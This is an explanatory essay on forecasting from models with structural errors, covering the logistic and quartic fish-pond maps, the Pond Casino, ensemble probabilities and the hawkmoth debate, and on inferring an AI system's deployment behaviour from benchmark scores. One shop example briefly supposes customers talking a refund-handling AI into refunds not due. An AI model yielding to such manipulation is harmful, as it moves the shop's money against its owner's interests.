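# Forecasting from structurally inadequate models and predicting real behaviour from benchmark scores

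## How models and benchmarks are used to make predictions

A scientific model is a set of equations, usually in the form of a computer program, that represents part of the world, such as the atmosphere or a fishery. That part is called the model's target system. Modellers run the program forward in time and forecast that the target system will behave similarly. Every model leaves things out, and many have basic equations that do not accurately describe the target system, often in ways that their builders know about but cannot yet fix. Weather services, insurers and governments still act on the forecasts.

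People who build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems also examine one thing to predict another. They test a system on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and use the score to predict how the system will do in deployment, meaning its use by real people or on real equipment outside any test. The benchmark tasks usually differ from the tasks the system faces in deployment.

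### Three ways a model forecast can go wrong

*Scientific Uncertainty* (Bradley 2011), a philosopher's guide to error in modelling, uses the example of a fish pond. If N is this week's fish population as a share of the most the pond could hold, next week's share is 4N(1 − N). More fish produce more offspring, but the factor 1 − N limits the population as the pond gets crowded. Three different kinds of mistake can make a forecast from an equation like this wrong.

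The owner may miscount the fish, so that the forecast starts from the wrong state. If the equation starts at 0.300, it predicts that the pond will be about 4% full after ten weeks, but if it starts at 0.301, it predicts about 62%. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to the starting state chaos.

The owner may instead have the wrong number at the front of the equation. Perhaps these fish breed more slowly than the 4 implies, and 3.7 would be right. Numbers like this, which an equation requires but does not determine, are called its parameters.

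An equation for the number of fish in a pond may have no term for a heron that comes when the pond is full and stays away when fish are scarce. This omission is a structural model error, a difference between the model's equations and the workings of the target system that no choice of parameter values removes.

Better measurement reduces the miscount, but errors in this equation roughly double each week, so halving the counting error extends the useful forecast by only about a week. Scientists can sometimes measure parameters separately, as they do with the thermal conductivity of air. Otherwise they can tune the model by choosing the parameter values that best reproduce past records and then checking those values against records they had set aside. Neither method accounts for the heron. Tuning picks the best member of a family of equations, but as Bradley points out, it cannot correct a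 mistake in choosing the family.

Tuning can even hide the mistake. The pond's owner could choose a low breeding rate that happens to absorb the heron's catch, match last year's counts very well, and then forecast badly in the year the heron moves away. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (Yang, Semie and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in climate models, where new parameter values may bring the simulated temperature closer to observations while making the rainfall worse. Sometimes an error of this kind is detectable because the observed value lies outside the range of every run, or because no single setting fits all the observations together. Golaz and colleagues used the second sign as a test in a 2007 paper that *CLUBB-SILHS* (2017) summarises. They tuned a cloud model separately to two sets of data. If no one value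 of a parameter fits both, some related part of the model's structure must be wrong.

Correcting a wrong equation in a model means finding a better one, which is slow work. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) attributes much of the improvement in weather forecasts to better representation of physical processes and better knowledge of the starting state. The title refers to the hawkmoth effect, the claimed tendency of small structural errors in a nonlinear model (one whose outputs do not change in proportion to its inputs) to ruin its forecasts.

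### From many runs to a probability

Since forecasters know that their starting states and parameters are uncertain, they rarely rely on one run. *Ensemble weather forecasting* (2020), a fact sheet from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes the usual alternative. The centre runs an ensemble of many simulations, each with slightly different initial conditions and a slightly altered model. Because 1,024 runs take 1,024 times the computing of one, each must use a simpler model than a single best-guess run could. Bradley gives the example of a severe storm that hit England in 1990, which ensemble forecasting predicted and a single best-guess forecast would have missed.

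Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, calculate the probability of an event as the share of ensemble runs in which it occurs. If 15 out of 50 runs produce more than 5 mm of rain in a town on Thursday, the forecast probability of that much rain is 30%.

Different ensembles explore different kinds of uncertainty. NCAR's *Chapter 7*, part of a primer from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, distinguishes runs of one model from different starting states, runs of one model with different parameter values, and runs of different models from different research groups. Only the last varies the equations substantially, and it is limited to equations that somebody has written. ECMWF notes that forecasters construct the starting state partly by running the model, so errors in the model also cause errors in the starting state. For climate projections, the Stanford Encyclopedia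 of Philosophy's *Climate Science* describes a long dispute over whether the share of runs that produce an outcome can be treated as the probability of that outcome in the real world.

Where outcomes arrive regularly, forecasters can check their probabilities against them. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak test. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. A forecaster who gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days is calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day, but only the first distinguishes rainy days from dry ones. Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can follow a procedure that guarantees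 calibration in the long run.

A scoring rule catches the difference. The best known is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. In Foster and Hart's example the first forecaster averages 0 and the second 0.25. The score is also proper, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define as follows: a forecaster who believes in a certain probability can expect no better score from stating any other. Suppose she believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and compare the score she should expect from saying so with the score she should expect from rounding up to certainty:

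- States 70%: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21
- States 100%: 0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (1 − 0)² = 0.30

Exaggerating adds 0.09 to the forecaster's expected score, where lower is better. In general, if she believes the probability is q and states p, her expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q.

Foster and Hart split the Brier score into the sum of two parts, which measure miscalibration and how mixed the outcomes are among days that received the same forecast. Someone who gives 75% on every wet day and 25% on every dry day scores 0.0625, all of it from miscalibration. That is far better than the 0.25 of the calibrated forecaster who always gives 50%. Anyone with a record of the outcomes can correct the miscalibration by relabelling the forecasts, but sorting wet days from dry ones takes knowledge of the weather. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007),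 in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, accordingly set forecasters the goal of making forecasts as concentrated, or sharp, as calibration allows.

All of this requires outcomes to score predictions against. *Probabilistic prediction without probabilities* (Smith, 2012) contrasts the roll of a die, next Saturday's high temperature, and the high temperature in Oxford during August 2084. Die rolls and Saturdays recur, but August 2084 will happen only once, long after people have had to decide what to do about it.

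### When a probability supports a decision

A forecast can be somewhat wrong and still do its job, if it leads the user to the choice that the true probability would have led to. Meteorologists make this precise with the cost-loss rule. A user can pay a cost C to protect against some harm, or do nothing and suffer a loss L if the harm comes. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, lays out what a user who acts on warnings will pay in each case:

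| | Harm occurs | No harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, user protects | C | C |
| No warning, user does nothing | L | 0 |

Protection costs C whether or not the harm occurs. Doing nothing costs pL on average, where p is the probability of harm and L is the loss if it occurs. So the user should protect when pL is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

A fruit grower who can cover the crop for 1 unit of money, and would lose 20 to a frost, should cover it when the chance of frost is above a threshold of 1/20, or 5%. Leaving the crop open costs 0.02 on average if the chance is 0.1% and 1.8 if it is 9%, so covering is worthwhile only in the second case. A model that gives 0.1% when the truth is 9%, or the other way round, therefore leads the grower to the wrong decision. A model that gives 60% when the truth is 20% makes a much larger error in percentage points, but the grower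 still correctly covers the crop. A neighbour whose covers cost half as much as a lost crop has a threshold of 50%, so the second error would lead to the wrong decision and the first would not. How accurate a probability has to be depends on who uses it and for what. A decision-relevant probability is one that is good enough, for the purpose at hand, to bet on, set an insurance premium by or base a policy on.

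Palmer and Richardson use the rule to put a value on whole forecasting systems. On their scale, a perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast based only on how often the event happens on average scores 0. For forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day over Europe in the summer of 2014, ECMWF's ensemble beat its more detailed single forecast at every ratio of cost to loss. For users with very high or very low ratios, the single forecast was no more valuable than the long-run average. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1966 that the average of this value over all ratios equals a rescaled Brier score, so a better score means better decisions on average across all possible users, but not necessarily for the grower at 5%.

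The rule is also based only on average losses, and some users care more about avoiding a ruinous season. In Stephenson's example, harm occurs on one day in thirty and the threshold is 10%. The warning system with the lowest average loss raises false alarms on 8% of harmless days, compared with 23% for the system that best limits very large losses.

### What a benchmark score is an average of

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four parts of a machine learning benchmark: a problem that fixes what the system has to predict, a standard dataset with one portion for training and another for evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. MNIST, one of the oldest benchmarks, uses small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The system has to name each digit, and the metric is the share it gets right, about 99.87% for current methods. Newer benchmarks for language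 models often bundle several problems, datasets and metrics, which raises the question of how to combine the results.

A benchmark score is an average over items. The metric assigns each item an error, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the benchmark's operator averages these errors. Two systems that each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly both have 80% accuracy, even if they got different questions wrong.

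A system's average score on a benchmark is a good estimate of how it would do on further questions of the same kind if three conditions hold. First, the questions must be independent of the system, which means, among other things, that its developers did not train it on them. Second, the questions must be drawn independently from a single population. Third, there must be enough of them. At a score of 80%, the uncertainty from the random choice of questions is about 2.5 percentage points either way with 1,000 questions and about 8 with 100. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough.

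The tasks a model faces in deployment usually come from a different population from the benchmark questions. For example, a shop might choose a language model to handle refund requests because it scored 80% on questions about consumer law.

- **Other tasks.** The benchmark's questions are short and complete, and each has one right answer. A refund request may run over several days, and part of the job is to find out what the customer wants.
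- **Other users and tools.** Specialists wrote the questions with care. Customers leave out the order number, and the shop has connected the system to its payment software, so a mistake now moves money.
- **Other incentives.** The model's developer gained from a high place on the leaderboard and may have trained the system with that in view. Some customers gain from talking it into refunds they are not due, and no benchmark question was trying to do that.

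The 80% may still be useful to the shop, since models with high scores on consumer law may also handle refunds well. That is a separate claim, which the three conditions do not cover.

### The form that the two questions share

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the step from a score to a wider conclusion as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M and assumptions A together imply an inference I. They take the idea from educational testing, where stating and defending such assumptions is called a validity argument. Forecasts from models have the same form. The output of an imperfect model, plus assumptions about how the model relates to the target system, yields a claim about that system.

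If 30% of a model's runs end in a flood, a forecaster might claim that the chance of a flood is 30%. This assumes that the runs are spread out in roughly the same way as the real possibilities. Smith holds that probabilities estimated from a model apply only to the model's runs, not to events in the world. The question is when, if ever, someone who knows that the model's equations are wrong may treat its output as a probability to base decisions on.

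In the shop example, the AI system scores 80% on a consumer law benchmark, and the prediction is that it will handle most refund requests properly. This assumes that whatever produced the score will carry over to other tasks, to dealing with customers while connected to payment software, and to people with reasons to cheat. The question is when a benchmark score can support a prediction of how an AI system will behave in use, and what further evidence is needed.

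## The case against using probabilities from structurally wrong models

Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith, Erica Thompson and their co-authors, many of whom worked at the London School of Economics (LSE), are the leading sceptics about probabilities from models with wrong equations. They think that someone who knows a nonlinear model has a structural error should not bet or set policy on its probabilities without a separate argument that the error does no harm. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) defends this view with a thought experiment and computer simulations. It claims that even the slightest structural error compromises a nonlinear model's ability to give decision-relevant probabilities. It also argues that structural error is a worse problem than chaos, because forecasters have a remedy for chaos but no comparable one for a wrong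 equation.

### The Demon and his two apprentices

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, now known as Laplace's Demon, that knew all the forces of nature and the exact present state of everything, and could calculate the whole future from them. Frigg and colleagues point out that the Demon needs unlimited computing power, knowledge of the true equations, and perfect observation of the starting state. They then give him two apprentices who can compute as well as he can. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equations but can measure the starting state only roughly. The Freshman Apprentice also measures roughly, and his equations are slightly wrong.

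The Senior knows that a small error in her measurement will grow until any single forecast is worthless. So she starts with a probability distribution over all the states that fit her measurement, and moves it forward in time using the true equations. If the distribution was right at the start, it gives the right probabilities at every later time, given what she knew when she began. She can use those probabilities to bet sensibly on the future state.

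The Freshman copies her method with his own equations, so he needs an extra assumption, that a model close to the truth gives probabilities close to the right ones. Frigg and colleagues call this the closeness-to-goodness link. Let ΔU be the difference between what the two sets of equations predict one step ahead, and let Δp be the difference between the probabilities they give t steps ahead. The assumption is that if ΔU is small, Δp is small for every t.

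Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, use the term "default position" for the practice of treating the share of runs in an imperfect ensemble that produce an outcome as the probability of that outcome. They accept that the resulting numbers obey the mathematical rules of probability, but deny that this makes them relevant to decisions.

### A pond with a slightly different equation

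The Demon tests his apprentices on a fish pond. The Freshman uses the equation from the previous section, with x for this week's population and x′ for next week's:

x′ = 4x(1 − x)

The true law, which the Demon and the Senior know, is

x′ = 4x(1 − x) × [(1 − e) + (4/5)e(1 + x − x²)]

where e is a small number, here 0.1. If e were 0, the square bracket would equal 1 and the two laws would be the same. Mathematicians call the Freshman's equation the logistic map, and Frigg and colleagues call the true one the quartic map, because it contains x to the fourth power. The Freshman cannot turn one into the other by changing the 4 at the front of his equation, so his error is structural.

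The Freshman's error over one week is small. If he predicts y for next week, the true law gives y − 0.02y(1 − y). His prediction is therefore never too low, and it is too high by at most 0.005, or half a percentage point of the pond's capacity. The error is largest when he predicts a half-full pond. At x = 0.85344, for example, he predicts 0.5003 and the true figure is 0.4953. The two curves are hard to tell apart on a graph.

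When the step is repeated, the equation's error doubles each week, just as a miscount does, and the equation adds a new error every week. Seven doublings turn an error of 0.005 into 0.64. From a starting share of exactly 0.3, the true law gives a pond about 35% full after ten weeks, while the Freshman's equation gives 4%.

This shows only that a single forecast fails, and chaos would have ruined that forecast anyway because the starting fish count is never exact. The closeness-to-goodness link concerns probabilities. To test it, Frigg and colleagues picked a true starting population at random and scattered 1,023 more starting points around it in a bell curve to represent the uncertainty in the count. They moved all 1,024 points forward under the Freshman's equation and, separately, under the true one. They then divided the range from empty to full into 32 bins and counted the points in each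 bin for each equation.

After two and four weeks, the two sets of counts overlapped fairly well, but after eight weeks they hardly overlapped. The Senior's distribution was still concentrated around the true population, while the Freshman gave high probabilities to outcomes that did not happen and very low probabilities to the outcomes that did.

Bradley, Frigg and colleagues, in *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, turn the result for week eight into a bet on whether the pond will be more or less than half full. Nearly all the Freshman's points lie in the lower half and nearly all the true points in the upper half, so a bookmaker who trusted the Freshman would offer very long odds on the upper half, the likelier outcome. In a similar run in the 2013 paper, the model's probability for the upper half was about 0 when the correct figure was about 90%. Suppose the pond is overcrowded when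 it is more than half full, and the owner can pay to protect it against overcrowding. Under the cost-loss rule, he should pay whenever protection costs less than about 90% of the loss it would prevent, but if he used the model's probability he would almost never pay.

### How often the forecasts separate

A critic could suspect that Frigg and colleagues chose an unlucky starting point. They therefore repeated the calculation from 2,048 random ones, and compared the two distributions in each case by their relative entropy. For each bin, this measure takes the logarithm of the Freshman's probability divided by the true one, weights it by the Freshman's probability, and adds up the results:

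S = Σ p_F ln(p_F / p_T)

Here p_F is the Freshman's probability for a bin, p_T is the true probability, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the distributions are identical, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and so is S. If there are two bins with true probabilities of 90% and 10%, a Freshman who gives 50% to each scores 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

If the Freshman gives some probability to a bin that has none under the true law, S is infinite. Since a bin may be empty only because 1,024 points are too few to reach it, Frigg and colleagues gave every empty bin a probability of 1/32,768. This limits S to about 10.4. A forecast spread evenly over eight bins, all empty under the true law, would score about 8.3, close to the 8.23 for the pair of distributions in the worked example.

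At week eight, the Freshman's probabilities were close to the true ones in about a quarter of the 2,048 cases. In almost half, the relative entropy was 7 or more, which means the two distributions barely overlapped. These shares depend somewhat on the set-up. In the 2013 paper, which used 49 bins, about a third of the forecasts were as bad as the worked example, a third overlapped the true distribution by about half, and a third were good.

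The results also depend on how precisely the owner counted. Two clouds of points can separate only while both are narrow. If the first count had been much less precise, each cloud would have covered most of the range by week eight, and they would have overlapped. So the damage is greatest when a forecaster's measurements are good compared with his equation, which is also when he has the most reason to feel confident.

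The Freshman cannot limit his model to the quarter of cases where it works, because he cannot tell which they are. He would have to compare the model with the true law, and if he had the true law he would not need the model. Frigg and colleagues allow one exception in a footnote. Where a system keeps returning to similar states, a forecaster may be able to learn from experience where the model fails. The pond is such a system, and an owner who kept records for years could correct some of his errors. A forecaster concerned with the climate of the 2080s has no such record.

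### The Pond Casino

The four-week forecasts looked fairly good, so Frigg and colleagues test whether the Freshman only needs to stay within that limit by having him open a casino. In each round, customers bet on which of the 32 bins the fish population will be in four weeks later. He pays out at odds equal to 1 divided by his probability for the winning bin, the standard rule for a fair bet. If he gives a bin a probability of 1/10, a winning bet of £1 returns £10.

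Nine customers arrive with £1,000 each. The first bets only on bins to which the house assigns a probability above 1/2, the second on those between 1/4 and 1/2, the third on those between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on down to the ninth, who bets on bins at 1/256 or less. Each stakes a tenth of his current wealth per round, wins or loses according to the true law, and leaves if his wealth falls below £1.

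After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine bettors had at least ten times their starting money, and the other two were broke. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino a starting capital of £1,000,000 and ran the simulation from 2,048 random starting points. In most runs the casino went bankrupt within a few rounds, and after 40 rounds it had gone bankrupt in all of them.

A forecast that looks nearly right can still lose a lot of money when it is used to set odds. If the house gives an event a probability of p and the true probability is q, a £1 bet returns q/p pounds on average. A bet on an event that the house puts at 1/200, but whose true probability is 1/20, returns an average of £10 for each pound staked. If the house overstates the probability instead, it gains, but never more than the stake. A small absolute error therefore costs far more in a bin with a probability near zero than in one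 near 1/2. Two distributions can look alike on a chart and still differ tenfold in the bins where both bars are short. Insurers face the same risk when they sell cheap cover against an event to which their model assigns a very low probability.

The argument depends on the customers' ignorance. Somebody who knew the true law could beat the Freshman, but that would only show that knowing more than the bookmaker is an advantage. These nine customers know nothing that the house does not. They do not study the pond or keep track of past results. Each bets on every event whose posted odds fall within a certain range. If events that the house puts at 1 in 10 really happened 1 time in 10, a customer who backed all of them would break even on average. Steady profits for such a customer mean that the stated probabilities do not match the frequencies, so the casino is in effect a test of calibration.

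The casino might have failed only because an ensemble of 1,024 points gives a rough estimate of small probabilities, even with the right equation. But Bradley and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the same kinds of customer do not make consistently large gains when the house sets its odds from a model with no structural error. This supports their diagnosis that the casino failed because its equation was wrong, not because it used ensembles to set odds.

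Frigg and colleagues also take the casino's ruin to show that the Freshman's probabilities misrepresent what he has reason to believe. They tentatively propose that he offer shorter odds, whose implied probabilities add up to more than one.

### No starting state fits the observations

The Freshman reads the exact starting population over the Demon's shoulder, but knowing it does not help him. His equation and the true one give different results from the same starting point, as the ten-week figures of 4% and 35% show.

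Replacing the true starting state with another may not make the wrong equation follow the real pond either. Judd and Smith (2004) examine the general problem in *Indistinguishable states II*. They note that even with a perfect model of a chaotic system, an endless series of imprecise observations cannot identify the present state exactly. It leaves a set of candidate states, each at the end of a history that fits all the observations. The true state is in this set, so a forecaster can draw an ensemble from the set and run it forward. With an imperfect model and an endless series of observations, they find it "almost certain" that the set is empty.

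Their reasoning is easiest to see when the measurement errors follow a bell curve. Let x_t be the real state at time t, expressed in the model's variables, and y_t the state in a run of the model. The run remains a candidate only if the sum of (y_t − x_t)² over the whole past is finite. A run that stays close to the real history but keeps missing it by a little is ruled out, because infinitely many small squares of similar size add up to infinity. Enough observations together reveal a mismatch that is too small to detect in any one of them. A run can therefore remain a candidate only if it matches the system's long-term behaviour exactly, which for a chaotic system would in effect require a perfect model.

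The result depends on an infinite record. Some runs of an imperfect model may still fit a short record, and Judd and Smith accept that this becomes more likely the shorter the record is. How long the record must be to rule out every run depends on the size of the model's error and the precision of the observations.

Judd and Smith also give an example with records only 16 steps long. The real system consisted of two linked copies of the Ikeda map, a set of chaotic equations that originally described light in an optical cavity. The model left out one of the copies, which made it wrong by about 2% at each step. They then estimated the present state from the observations, assuming that the model was perfect. Some of the estimates were far from the truth even when the observations contained no errors, because the method was designed to find a history that obeyed the model's equations, which the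 real history did not.

When Judd and Smith allowed for an error in the model, the bias fell by more than half. They replaced ordinary model runs with pseudo-orbits, which are histories that may depart slightly from the model's equations at every step. Some pseudo-orbit always fits the observations, but forecasting with pseudo-orbits requires assumptions about the size and distribution of the departures. Judd and Smith call the true distribution unknowable, though in this example their method recovered its approximate size, putting the typical departure between 0.012 and 0.033 when the actual figure was around 0.02.

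Forecasters who run an ensemble from slightly different starting states assume that one of the possible states is the right one. Judd and Smith write that with an imperfect model "there need be no initial state to be uncertain of". An ensemble may still be useful, but it cannot be justified the way the Senior Apprentice justifies hers.

### Why not average over all possible models?

Bayesian statisticians assign probabilities to anything they are unsure of and revise them as evidence comes in. They would reply that the Freshman, by using a single model, has in effect given it a probability of 1, although he knows it is wrong. They would say he should instead run every model that might be true and average the forecasts, weighting each by how probable he thinks its model is. The final probabilities would then reflect his uncertainty about the equation as well as the fish count.

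Frigg and colleagues reject this reply. Nobody could run all the models, but their main objections would hold even with unlimited computing power. Nobody has defined the set of "all possible models" of a pond or a climate, and Frigg and colleagues doubt that anyone could. Even if the set were defined, forecasters would need a way to assign probabilities across it. For a single number between 0 and 1, a natural starting point is to give equal probability to intervals of equal length. But a model is a function, and the set of all functions has no such ready-made notion of size.

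They overstate the technical difficulty when they say it is unclear how to put probabilities on functions at all. Statisticians do so routinely, for example with Gaussian processes, which make smooth functions more probable than jagged ones. It is harder to decide which of the many available assignments a forecaster should choose. The choice is already arbitrary within the small family of laws that contains the true one for the pond. Suppose the Freshman learned that the truth had the quartic form, but knew only that e lay between 0 and 1. If he spread his belief evenly over values of e, he would put the chance that e is below 0.1 at 10%. If he spread it evenly over values of the square root of e, he would put the same chance at about 32%. Nothing he knows about fish favours one choice over the other, and the problem is far worse for the set of all possible models.

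Even after he had chosen, the averaged forecast would still differ from the one that the true law gives, so it would not restore the Senior's probabilities. He would also be limited to models that somebody has thought of, and the true one may not be among them.

These points count strongly against recovering the true probabilities by averaging, but less against the more modest aim of improving on a single model's probabilities. A forecaster who averages over several models, or adds an allowance for error, may get probabilities that still differ from the Senior's but are much safer to bet on than the Freshman's. Judd and Smith themselves suggest that using several models with very different structures may be the best practical defence against the faults of any one of them.

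### What the argument leaves standing

The LSE group does not want people to discard imperfect models. Frigg and colleagues say such a model can help scientists understand how a process works and still give poor numerical forecasts. They also think using models only for qualitative understanding would go too far, since the Freshman's numerical forecasts were good in some cases.

How much harm a structural error does depends on what the forecaster is trying to predict. The Freshman can safely say that the population will stay between empty and full, and with experience he could become confident about other general features of the pond. But according to Frigg and colleagues, he cannot say whether the population will fall within a narrow range on a particular date, or how probable that is. Asking a coarser question does not always help. The bet on whether the pond would be more or less than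 half full had only two possible outcomes, but he still got it badly wrong because it concerned a particular week.

The two distributions also grow similar again if the simulation continues. By week 16, and still at week 32, both look much like the pond's long-term distribution (its natural measure), and the starting count no longer matters. Under the logistic map, the population spends about 11% of weeks in the lowest 1/32 of its range, another 11% in the highest 1/32, and only about 2% in a band of the same width in the middle. An owner could apparently use the wrong equation to get a fair estimate of how often the pond would be nearly empty over many years.

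Frigg and colleagues accept this for the pond, though they note that nobody has rigorously proved it even there. They do not expect it to hold in general, since two similar equations can have different long-term patterns. They add that climate conditions are changing, so the forecasts have no fixed pattern to settle into.

Their main real-world target is detailed local forecasts for distant dates, such as the probabilities that the UK Climate Projections of 2009 gave for the hottest day in London in 2080. They do not doubt global warming itself, for which they cite basic physics and observations. In *Climate Change*, a page about his research, Frigg writes that decisive action on climate change is imperative and that the limits of predictability are no excuse for inaction.

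The largest gap in the argument is the step from the pond to other systems. The simulations provide a counterexample, which is enough to refute the closeness-to-goodness link as a universal rule, but they do not show how often the link fails in models of the weather, the climate or an economy. Frigg and colleagues conceded in 2013 that they had "no hard and fast argument" that the logistic map is typical. In 2014 they added that mathematicians have no general guarantee that small changes to an equation leave its behaviour intact. They also admitted that the further step from diverging behaviour to diverging probabilities was plausible but not rigorously proved. They therefore argue that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should have to show that small errors in its equations do not matter. The philosopher Eric Winsberg and other critics reply that the mathematics does not justify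 placing the burden of proof on the model's users.

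## Whether small structural errors usually ruin forecasts

The LSE group argues that the fish pond is typical of nonlinear models, citing theorems about how a system's behaviour changes when its equations change slightly. Critics reply that these theorems have little to do with forecasting.

### Structural stability and its theorems

Mathematicians call a system structurally stable if its trajectories keep their overall pattern when its equations change slightly. A pendulum with no friction is not structurally stable. It would swing for ever, and on a graph of its speed against its angle, every swing would trace the same closed loop. With even the slightest friction, the loop becomes a spiral that winds inwards until the pendulum hangs still. This counts as a different pattern because a spiral never closes, so stretching the graph like a rubber sheet could not turn the loop into the spiral.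 An ordinary pendulum is structurally stable, since it still spirals to rest with a little more or less friction.

Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, gives the formal definition for systems that move in steps. Let f be the law that turns each state into the next, and g a slightly different law. They have the same pattern if there is a way h of relabelling the states such that

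h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

for every state x. In words, taking a step under f and then relabelling leads to the same place as relabelling first and then taking a step under g. The relabelling may stretch the space of states but not tear it. The law f is structurally stable if every law close enough to it has the same pattern. In the usual version, two laws are close if their values and their rates of change both nearly agree.

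Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin introduced structural stability in 1937 for systems with two variables. In 1962 Maurício Peixoto proved that an arbitrarily small change to the equations can make any system on a closed surface, such as a sphere, structurally stable. Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that this is not always possible in higher dimensions. He found a four-dimensional space on which a region of systems contains no structurally stable member. Small enough changes to a system inside that region produce only other unstable systems.

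Frigg and colleagues cite these theorems as reason to think the pond's behaviour is common, though they present this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. Erica Thompson drew the connection to climate models in her doctoral thesis, where she coined the term "hawkmoth effect" by analogy with the butterfly effect (sensitivity to the starting state). On a conference poster, Thompson (2013) argued that mathematicians have proved structural stability only for a very restricted class of systems, and that no climate simulation meets the conditions for belonging to it. Improving the physics in a complex model may therefore not make its output more accurate.

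Lam sets out the resulting argument in three steps. First, climate models have structural errors. Second, structural stability is not generic among systems of this kind, so we should not expect climate models to have it. Third, a model with structural errors and no structural stability can therefore mislead people who base decisions on it. Nobody disputes that climate models have errors, so the argument depends on what "generic" means and how much harm a lack of stability does.

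### What "not generic" means

In this branch of mathematics, a property is generic if every system either has it or is arbitrarily close to systems that do. A property can therefore be generic even if almost no systems have it. For example, being a fraction is generic among the numbers from 0 to 1, because there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number, but a number picked at random from that range has zero probability of being a fraction.

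Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Eric Winsberg argue in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* that Smale's theorem does not show that most systems are unstable, or even that instability is generic. The theorem shows only that structural stability is not generic in higher dimensions. Instability cannot be generic where stable systems exist. By definition, all systems close enough to a structurally stable one have the same pattern, so they are stable too.

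Claiming that most systems are unstable requires a natural way to measure the size of a set of equations. The LSE group denied that one exists when they rejected averaging over all possible models, so the same objection applies to any claim they make about what most models do.

Lam accepts that "most" is the wrong word and that some classes of climate model may be structurally stable. He still thinks Smale's theorem strongly indicates that modellers should not assume stability. Checking whether a model is stable is hardly feasible. Lam cites James McWilliams, who works on ocean and atmosphere models and expected them to be structurally unstable, but found this hard to establish because their states have so many dimensions.

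### Whether instability resembles chaos

Suppose someone did show that a climate model was structurally unstable. That would reveal very little about its forecasts, according to Nabergall and colleagues, because a lack of structural stability is much weaker than chaos. In the form of chaos that people usually mean by the butterfly effect, almost every nearby starting state leads somewhere else, and the gap grows exponentially:

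gap at time t ≈ (gap at the start) × e^(λt)

λ is the growth rate, and the pond's weekly doubling corresponds to a λ of about 0.69 per week. A forecaster who knows λ and the size of the miscount can work out how long the forecast will be useful.

Structural instability doesn't allow such a calculation. A system is structurally unstable if, no matter how strictly we define "similar", at least one similar system has a different pattern. All the other similar systems could behave almost identically. The one with the different pattern may also take a very long time to differ noticeably, or never do so. Nabergall and colleagues summarise the contrast by saying that chaos makes things as bad as possible, while a lack of structural stability only means that they are not as good as possible.

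The difference can be harmless, as the frictionless pendulum shows. If a real pendulum loses 0.1% of the width of its swing each time, the frictionless model is about 1% out after ten swings. After a thousand, the real pendulum has lost about 63% of its swing and the model is useless. The two patterns differ completely from the first moment, but the effect on a forecast depends on how far ahead it extends. Nabergall and colleagues make the same point with the solar system, which astronomers predict extremely well even though it is structurally unstable. They concede in a footnote that the differences between models of the Earth's orbit do matter to scientists who use the orbit to date ancient climates.

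The pendulum also counts against the LSE group's focus on nonlinear models, because its equation is linear for small swings but still structurally unstable. Nabergall and colleagues call nonlinearity a red herring here, since it appears in none of the theorems.

They add that the standard definition of structural stability does not apply to the pond. It covers only laws that can run backwards, and the Freshman's equation cannot, because populations of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. This objection is weaker than the others because, as they acknowledge, another definition covers such laws, and under it the equation is structurally stable for many breeding rates. It is not stable at the Freshman's rate of 4, since at some rates arbitrarily close to 4 the population settles into a repeating cycle.

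Structural stability also protects forecasts less than either side suggests. A system that moves continuously is structurally stable if small changes to it preserve the overall pattern of its paths, even if they alter the timing. A pendulum clock is stable in this sense, because a small change to its mechanism leaves it repeating the same kind of cycle. But if that change makes the clock gain ten seconds a day, it will be about an hour fast after a year.

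Some chaotic systems are also structurally stable. If the law governing such a system changes slightly, each original trajectory still has a close counterpart, but the counterpart generally starts from a slightly different state. If a forecaster runs both laws from the same state, chaos makes the results diverge. A narrow ensemble would go wrong in the same way, so proving that a system is structurally stable would not guarantee good probabilities.

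### Whether the pond's two equations are really close

The pond example could still serve as a warning without the theorems. Frigg and colleagues call its two equations close because their predictions for next week never differ by more than 0.005. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* contains two theorems meant to show that this standard is too easy to meet.

One recipe is to mix 99.9% of the Freshman's equation with 0.1% of any other equation whose values lie between 0 and 1. The mixture's prediction for next week never differs from the Freshman's by more than 0.001, and a smaller addition can make the difference as small as one likes. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that the neighbours of any equation include some that soon diverge from it and others that stay close for ever, so finding one that diverges is no surprise. They want an argument that the mistakes weather modellers make resemble the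 one in the pond example.

The other theorem is that a polynomial can have large coefficients and still be almost zero everywhere between 0 and 1. For example, x² − 2x³ + x⁴ never exceeds 0.0625 there, but at x = 3 it equals 36. Nabergall and colleagues think the difference between the pond's two laws is also large, and looks small only because the graph stops at 0 and 1.

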